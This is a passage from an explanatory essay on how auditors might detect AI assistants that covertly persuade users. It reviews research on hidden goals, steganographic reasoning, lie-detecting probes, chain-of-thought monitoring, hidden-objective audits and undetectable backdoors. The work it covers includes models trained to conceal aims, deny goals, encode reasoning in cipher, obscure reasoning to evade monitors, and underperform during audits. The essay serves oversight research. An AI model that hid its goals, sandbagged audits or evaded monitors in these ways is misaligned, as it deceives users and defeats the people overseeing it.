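Exposure is probably a large part of the explanation. The people choosing an e-book had to talk about books, and every physician had to discuss the case. The political chatbot could pursue its goal only when its user brought up one economic policy, which most people probably don't do often when they use an assistant for emails and recipes. The open conversation, by contrast, reached everyone in its group.

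The average shift of about 0.034 could mean that about one user in ten had a covert conversation as persuasive as the open one and the rest had none. It could also mean that every user met many covert arguments and found almost all of them unconvincing. The difference matters for a monitor because in the first case a few users would have changed their views a great deal.

People also held their views more firmly in the political study. Most of the Kindle readers had probably never heard of most of the titles, and a bad choice had little consequence for them. The political chatbot argued against something the user already believed. This helps explain why a covert chatbot moved book choices by 14 points and political opinions by one. It cannot explain the tenfold gap between groups within the political study, because both groups had views on the same kind of question and a single open conversation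 changed opinions substantially.

A 14-point shift in what people choose also cannot be compared directly with a 1-point shift in what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but no correlation between those effects and the effects on attitudes.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. The field experiment supports this claim for political views. The lack of real-world evidence of persuasion is weaker support, because observers would not notice covert persuasion that succeeded.

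The conclusion is much less reassuring for a shopping assistant. Its users come for a recommendation, so the subject it is meant to influence comes up every time, and they often have no firm view beforehand. Salvi and colleagues' experiment is closer to this situation than the political experiment is.

### The cost of hiding the goal

In both the book and political experiments, the covert version had less effect than the more open one. This fits the trade-off between concealment and influence that the theory predicts.

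The book experiment gives the cleaner comparison, because the models, the catalogue and the length of the task were much the same. Hiding the intent cut the chatbot's influence from 34.4 points to 13.8 (a 60% fall) and its detection score from 14.3 points to 5.9 (a 59% fall), both measured relative to the chatbot that only changed the order. The detection figures are uncertain, so the near-match is partly luck, but it suggests that the models became less noticeable largely by persuading less, rather than by finding a much subtler way to persuade just as well.

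In the political experiment, the covert chatbot both hid its goal and waited for an opening to pursue it. It might have had little effect even if it had announced its goal each time the policy came up, so the difference between 0.034 and 0.36 does not isolate the effect of concealment.

The advisers in Sabour and colleagues' study fit the pattern less well. The adviser with psychological tactics drew suspicion more often in the financial situations, though perhaps by chance, but it did not move more people to a harmful option.

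None of these results tests the theoretical limit on influence, because nobody measured the total variation distance between the chatbots' outputs. The limit also concerns the best possible monitor, and the participants' choices showed that they were poor monitors. Testing how close real persuaders come to the limit would require estimating the distance and the effect in the same experiment. The published figures can still be used with the inequality to calculate a minimum distance. Hidden persuasion moved book choices by 13.8 points, so the concealed chatbot's conversations must have differed from those of the chatbot that only changed the order by a total variation distance of at least about 0.14, and a better monitor would have had some difference to find.

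### Detecting manipulative replies automatically

Software might detect manipulation that users miss. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that monitors a conversation as it happens and warns the user about manipulation. A classifier selected from nine open models checks each chatbot turn for five patterns: agreeing or flattering excessively, favouring a brand, implying human feelings or memories, slipping in content the user did not ask for, and giving harmful advice.

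In a test of the tool, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted manipulative turns into both tasks. Participants could flag suspicious turns, but 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative ones. Flattery was especially effective. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and went along with it 77% of the time.

Without the tool, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of detection lowered the rate to 53.7%, even though participants who received them did not flag significantly more turns or report more awareness of manipulation. When the tool also required a written response to each warning, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from the rate without the tool. Briefing people about manipulation before they started did not significantly help either.

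No group received warnings at random moments, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from accurate detection. Some of it may have come from warnings making people more careful in general. That would still protect users, but it would not help a monitor decide whether to accuse an agent.

A detector that judges each turn separately also needs a very low false alarm rate. If it wrongly flags 5% of innocent turns and the errors are independent, an innocent conversation of 20 turns has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Users would soon ignore the warnings, and a monitor who accused every flagged agent would accuse nearly all agents within a day.

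The error rates are hard to measure because someone must first decide which turns are manipulative. The researchers in the AI Watchdog experiment scripted each manipulation, but human coders who checked the conversations agreed with the script substantially but not completely. Real conversations have no script to compare such judgments with. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe SHIELD, a detector of manipulative engagement by companion chatbots. Its developers tested it on artificial single exchanges instead of live conversations.

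Even a perfect detector of these patterns would not detect hidden goals. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a benchmark in which such patterns appeared in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. If ordinary assistants flatter their users that often, flattery in a suspect assistant is weak evidence of an undisclosed aim. As with warmth of tone, the monitor would have to check whether the flattery favours one choice.

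The kettle persuader would escape such a classifier altogether, because a single recommendation of kettle A does not count as brand bias.

### When disclosure weakens persuasion

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI has little effect on how much it persuades them. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults, each of whom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal, although participants knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the chatbot.

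Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone shown the label remembered it. The label probably made no difference because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports a similar result for written messages. In an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, labels that attributed the text to an AI or to a human expert did not change how persuasive it was.

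A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't leave it sooner. The researchers cannot say which part of the disclosure reduced the effect. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide something may be more off-putting than learning that it has a position.

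Warning people about a model's bias can also reduce its influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short message stating that the model was biased against the participant's party cut persuasion by 28%. The chatbot was correcting a false belief, so the warning made an accurate correction less effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson about AI also offers some protection.

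Commercial disclosures look weaker. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a slight rise. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The effect was just as strong when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

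One explanation for the book result is that the label gave readers no good reason to refuse. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit the reader as any other. That can't explain the fund result, because following the advice there was plainly a mistake. Perhaps political disclosures work better because people already have a view to defend, whereas someone who knows little about funds or kettles has no alternative to the advice. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same disclosure in both settings.

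Revealing a chatbot's persuasive goal weakened persuasion in one experiment, and hiding it weakened persuasion in another, because the experiments changed different things. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same chatbot for everyone and changed only what people knew about it. Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, so it had to change what it wrote. A chatbot is therefore more persuasive when users don't know its goal, but less persuasive if it has to tone down its replies to keep the goal hidden.

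The disclosure that worked best was a statement of the assistant's purpose, which the operator of a covert persuader will not volunteer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that such statements depend on what the operator reports and can be misleading, and they argue that the statements should be binding and open to audit. An auditor would have to check the stated purpose against what the assistant does.

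## Evidence beyond the text: users' choices and the model's internals

To check an assistant's stated purpose, an auditor can read its replies, observe what readers do with them and, if the developer cooperates, examine the model's internal activity.

### How to calculate the steganographic gap

The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues compares how much a sender's text, Z, helps a suspected receiver with how much it helps a trusted agent of similar ability that has no key. The auditor chooses a task with known correct answers and a way of scoring it, such as the percentage of answers that are right. Both agents attempt the task without Z and then with it. Each agent's improvement is the usable information it gets from Z, and the gap is the difference between the two improvements:

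gap = (receiver's score with Z − receiver's score without Z) − (trusted agent's score with Z − trusted agent's score without Z)

In the earlier example, the assistant's replies raised the accuracy of the receiver, the pricing software, at guessing who lives alone from 70% to 100%. If hints in the ordinary wording raise the trusted agent's accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gap is 30 − 6, or 24 percentage points. Dividing by the receiver's 30-point improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.8, so the trusted agent could not obtain four-fifths of the receiver's gain in accuracy.

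In the formal definition, each score is the best that any agent of that kind could achieve. An auditor can only estimate these scores by prompting the agents well. If she underestimates the trusted agent's score, she may raise a false alarm, and if she underestimates the receiver's, she may miss a hidden message.

The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not how much of it there is. One bit about the mayor's diagnosis could produce a large gap where thousands of irrelevant bits might produce none.

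### Tests of the gap

Current models are not yet good at hiding messages, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the skill. In most of their tests, one model was both sender and receiver, because they wanted to know whether a model could write reasoning that was useful to itself but not to a monitor.

In the simplest test, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on mathematics and other questions. A trusted copy of the model received the same reasoning with some words in a simple cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all words in cipher. When the trusted model was much weaker, the gap was negative with few words in cipher, because the weaker model gained more from readable reasoning than the receiver did.

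Another test used models that tracked a series of coin flips. One had learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A second could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails, and a third used no codewords.

| Receiver | Trusted agent | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
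| Same model as the trusted agent | Same model as the receiver | About 0 |

The gap was 0.70 in one case and 0.29 in another, although the trusted agent lacked two codewords in both, so the number of missing codewords does not determine the gap. The gap also shrank when the trusted agent had longer to think, because it sometimes worked out the code.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher about a program with a secret password. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller when the trusted agent was also based on GPT-4.1 rather than on GPT-5, perhaps because related models can decode each other's ciphers more easily.

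The choice of task can decide the result. The cipher changed letters but not digits. When the researchers left the numbers in the reasoning as digits, the trusted agent could still use the reasoning to answer mathematics questions, and the gap was near zero. On the same texts, the gap was large when the task depended on words, in this case spotting remarks that showed the model knew it was under evaluation. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks based on specific threats.

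To use this method, the auditor must also be able to replay the text to both agents, observe their responses safely and see the effect within the test. A receiver that stored the information and used it a month later would show no gap. A receiver that knew about the audit could also underperform on purpose. Anwar and colleagues reply that ignoring the text entirely would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to match the trusted agent's performance without knowing which agent the auditor was using.

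### Why persuasion may leave no gap

One of their experiments is close to persuasion. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted, but the model was penalised for any mention of nationality. It learned to write critical summaries of the English applications and warm summaries of the Welsh ones.

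With the summaries, the trained model and the untrained original both predicted the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time. The original gained more from the summaries, so the normalised gap was −1. Anwar and colleagues count this as a correct result, because any capable reader could use the summaries' tone to predict the decision. They note that in earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, much longer training produced a code that only the trained model could use.

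A covert persuader is in the same position as the loan model. If warm descriptions of kettle A make a customer 5 percentage points more likely to buy it, they may also make a trusted reader 5 points more likely to choose it, so the gap between them is zero even though the influence is real. A human customer and a language model acting as the trusted reader might respond differently, but that could simply reflect how people and models differ. A gap near zero is therefore evidence against a hidden message, but we can learn almost nothing from it about hidden influence.

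To measure influence, the auditor has to vary the assistant rather than the user. She randomly assigns each user to the suspect assistant or a trusted one, then compares what the two groups choose or believe. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. Because she compares users' reactions rather than the replies themselves, she doesn't need to know the baseline distribution of replies.

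### How many users the comparison needs

Researchers often plan an experiment for 80% power at the 5% level. In a monitor's terms, this means a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate for an effect of the expected size. If the two agents lead shares p and q of users to make some choice, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate, allowing for a shift in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the miss rate. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, and 40.7% did when it covertly promoted them. For these rates, the formula gives 178 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives about 180.

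For attitudes measured on a scale, where the agents' averages differ by d standard deviations, the formula is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The other two rows come from the political experiment, which found that eight weeks of covert argument had a small effect and a single open conversation had a much larger one.

| What the comparison has to detect | Size of the effect | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
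| Concealed promotion of books | 26.8% against 40.7% | About 180 |
| One openly persuasive political conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | About 120 |
| Eight weeks of covert political argument | 0.034 standard deviations | About 13,600 |

These figures use no information about users except their group. Adjusting for users' earlier answers can reduce the figures considerably. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and 13,600 falls to about 4,900.

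If the political experiment's 3,160 participants were split into three equal groups, an unadjusted comparison of two groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more, three and a half times the covert effect the study measured. Detecting the covert effect reliably would take about 27,200 people. Recruiting that many would be expensive for an outside auditor, but a company with millions of users could easily run a comparison of that size.

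Individual users rarely noticed the concealed promotion, so they are much worse monitors than an auditor who compares many people's choices. When each user's report was taken separately, the false alarm and miss rates summed to about 95%. Comparing the choices of 360 people lowers that sum to 25%. The auditor could also pool the reports, but this would take about 650 to 800 people per group, because 14.6% of users reported steering when the promotion was concealed and roughly 10% did when the chatbot only changed the order.

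The auditor has to decide in advance what to measure. In the book experiment the researchers knew which titles were sponsored. An auditor who tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. She could test each outcome at the 0.5% level instead, but she would then need a little over 300 users per group rather than 180.

### What can go wrong with a comparison

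The comparison is less reliable if the trusted agent is slanted too, and it will find no difference if both assistants favour kettle A equally. The chatbot that only reordered the books was also slightly slanted. The auditor could instead compare covert promotion with the ordinary search page, where 22.4% chose a sponsored book. That difference is bigger, so the test needs only about 100 people per group, but the auditor can't tell how much of the difference comes from persuasion and how much from using a chatbot at all.

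A difference in what people buy doesn't prove a hidden goal either, because a better adviser would also change their choices. Salvi and colleagues ruled out this explanation by picking the sponsored books at random, so a good adviser had no reason to favour them. Real sponsors aren't chosen at random, so an auditor would probably need a separate judgment of which product suited each customer, or need to know who was paying the developer.

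Small effects also take time to detect. If customers follow the 55% kettle persuader's advice only a fifth of the time, the comparison needs about 39,200 customers in each group. A shop with 1,000 customers a day would need 78 days to reach that number, and during that time about 390 people would buy A because of the tilt. Measuring effects that build up over months requires following the same people, and some will leave. If people leave one assistant at a higher rate than the other, the groups are no longer comparable.

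Consent is a harder problem, because telling people about the persuasion can change how well it works. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants a chatbot's persuasive instructions, they estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on each of 60 policy issues. An auditor who explained everything beforehand would therefore underestimate the assistant's effect on people who don't know about the persuasion. Explaining nothing is also a problem. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a discontinued field experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI agents post covertly persuasive comments on Reddit. The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised.

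A reasonable compromise is to ask users to join a comparison of assistants without telling them the exact question being studied, then explain it afterwards. If the suspect assistant already serves every customer, moving a random half to a trusted one exposes nobody to additional manipulation, so it is easier to justify than recruiting people to use the suspect assistant.

Running the comparison on ordinary traffic also makes it harder for an assistant to behave well only when tested. The assistant cannot identify a customer's group from the conversation, because customers are assigned to groups outside it. Recruited participants with a scripted task are easier to recognise. The developer could still make the assistant behave well throughout the trial, so the auditor should not announce the dates.

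### Probes for knowing falsehoods

Internal evidence could be much quicker, since it requires no users. The most developed method is the probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a knowing falsehood (a statement the model believes to be false). Most of these falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label them without guessing what the model believed.

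The probes transferred well to harder cases. On tests where an agent secretly carries out a second task alongside its official one, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes also needed far less compute to run.

The researchers then asked eight models with hidden goals whether they had a particular goal. Some denials were true and others false, with no way to tell which from the wording alone. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

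One of the eight was close to a covert persuader. When the system prompt said that the user was a business customer, the model steered questions about renting computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denied having this aim. With free users it behaved normally. On the business tier, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false alarm rate. On the free tier, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal, so an auditor posing as a free user would have found no sign of the goal in either the model's answers or the probe's results. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when it is playing the free-tier role.

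Hollinsworth and colleagues note that probes of this kind are not meant to detect statements that are true but misleading. The kettle persuader can truthfully say that A boils faster, so even a perfect probe would not flag this. The monitor could instead ask, "Are you trying to sell more of kettle A?", and the probe could then detect a knowingly false "no". But she has to guess the goal first, and an assistant that favours A out of habit, without representing this as an aim, could sincerely deny it.

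Even a good probe needs a large sample or a second line of evidence. If one assistant in a hundred has a hidden goal, and a probe has 94% detection and 2% false alarms, about two-thirds of the assistants it flags will have no hidden goal. Detection is also weaker when the target is broader than false statements. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught only 35.9% of deceptive runs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns. The probe for falsification alone caught 56.8% at the same false-alarm rate, and 18.9% when that rate was limited to 1%.

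### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

All these scores depend on the examples that researchers label as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we lack examples we can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

A signal can be false without any plan to deceive, as when a stick insect fools predators. The loan model may likewise describe English applicants critically by reflex. To tell a reflex from a plan, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the target would believe. For example, one could check whether a dog that whines to be let out gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

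Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. Researchers often collect examples of lying by putting a model in a story. In one widely used set, the model plays an agent who guards a secret facility and has to answer the President's questions about a break-in. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions in which the agent snapped to attention, then assured the President that everything was secure. This contradicted a fact in its instructions, but the model may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone.

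A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been an honest mistake. Falsehood probes don't require establishing intent, but they still depend on knowing what the model believes.

Recent results suggest that the problem arises in practice. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on lies that researchers had instructed a model to tell, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies it told spontaneously, where 0.5 is chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes could tell which instructions a model had been given even while it was processing inserted text that stated no answer. A probe may therefore score highly because it detects the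 instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

A probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that some "deception" probes were in effect trained to detect lies, so they could miss a persuader that misleads without lying.

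### What a model's reasoning gives away

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals an aim that is hidden in the answer. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave eight models hidden instructions and told the models not to mention them. Some instructions were harmless, such as using metric units, and others were harmful, such as promoting a fictional investment product.

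Several models mentioned their instructions more often when the instructions were harmful. For Qwen3-14B, the difference was 13.9 percentage points. When a keyword search found no mention of the instructions, a second model that read only the reasoning still named the harmful instruction's specific target 82% of the time. When the reasoning was written with no hidden instruction, the second model's guesses matched the target 12% of the time.

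The monitor could also often identify the target from the final answer alone. In a matched comparison, it did so in 58.2% of cases, compared with 80.6% from the reasoning. A model that nudges users towards one of two good kettles would probably be much harder to identify from one answer than a model pushing a fake investment.

The model might also reveal less in its reasoning. Shi and colleagues tested whether models exposed harmful instructions because they were harmful or because they clashed with the expert role the models were playing. When the researchers analysed both factors together, only the clash explained the exposure. Recommending kettle A fits a shopping assistant's role, so there may be little conflict for the reasoning to reveal.

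The models in this experiment had not been trained to hide their aims. Shi and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models for misbehaviour that a monitor found in their reasoning, and the models learned to conceal it. They also cite Zolkowski and colleagues, who cut a monitor's detection rate from about 96% to nearly 10% just by prompting models to obscure their reasoning. Reasoning is therefore most useful as evidence if the developer has not trained the model to make it look innocent.

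### Audits of models with hidden objectives

An auditor can combine these methods and add interviews, unusual prompts and inspection of the training data. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025. They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored replies, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in which an AI agent did the investigating. They trained each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Some behaviours resemble covert persuasion. One set of models subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tried to make users emotionally attached. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded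 if any was right.

| Investigator's tools or target models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, which had the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Average across tools on the hardest models | 22.2% |

The tools that looked inside the model did worse overall than the best ones that only varied the prompts. Some of the tools that looked inside the model found relevant clues that the investigator failed to use. For example, one tool detected features related to competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

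Internal evidence helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 successes each.

One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the tools for examining the models' internals helped. It succeeded by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator could then test how the model treated such users. With this technique, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model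 and 14 of 16 on another. A similar approach might expose an assistant that steers only hotel buyers, even if the auditor hadn't thought to test hotel buyers.

The models that were hardest to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is well behind the best current models, so a stronger one would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours from narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more gradually.

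Subtracting these success rates from 100% also doesn't give a miss rate in the usual sense. Every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. And when one of ten guesses is correct, the auditor still has to work out which one.

### Backdoors that no audit can find

Better audits have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by making tiny edits to an application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

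Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can create. The altered model changes its answer when an input contains a valid signature. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing examples of signed inputs does not help her make new ones. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe.

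The second result applies to an auditor who can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. For certain training methods, the company can follow the procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers used to start it. No feasible test can then tell the altered model from one trained honestly. The proof relies on stronger assumptions, namely that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result only for two simple kinds of model, neither of which is a language model.

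*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deeper networks. The altered and honest models are so close in total variation distance that an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which model they had. The networks must meet several restrictions, including a random first layer that training never changes. The backdoor also has a narrower effect, making very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but describe it as far from practical.

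So no audit can guarantee that an arbitrary model has no backdoor, at least if its developer is malicious and the cryptographic assumptions hold. Audits of real models may still succeed. Most hidden behaviours come from ordinary training, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one common way of planting them cannot have this cryptographic protection. If an attacker installs a trigger only through the labels on training examples, the training procedure itself can learn the trigger from examples. A defender with access to the whole model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the trigger, though getting those examples may be the hardest part.

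The limit is also less worrying for persuasion than it first appears. If nobody without the key can find an input that activates the first kind of backdoor, ordinary customers will almost never type one by accident, so the assistant will treat them as the honest model would. To steer them, someone with the key would have to alter their messages on the way to the assistant, and a randomised comparison on real traffic could then detect the effect on their choices.

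A simpler trigger, such as any mention of a hotel, would be set off by real customers' messages without anyone altering them. But an auditor could find it by trying enough ordinary messages, and the cryptographic guarantee would no longer apply.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The client could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company used them. The client could also add random noise to each input before the model sees it, which may destroy the hidden signal. Rewording each customer's message might be the nearest equivalent to adding noise for an assistant, though a developer who expected this could design a trigger that survives rewording.
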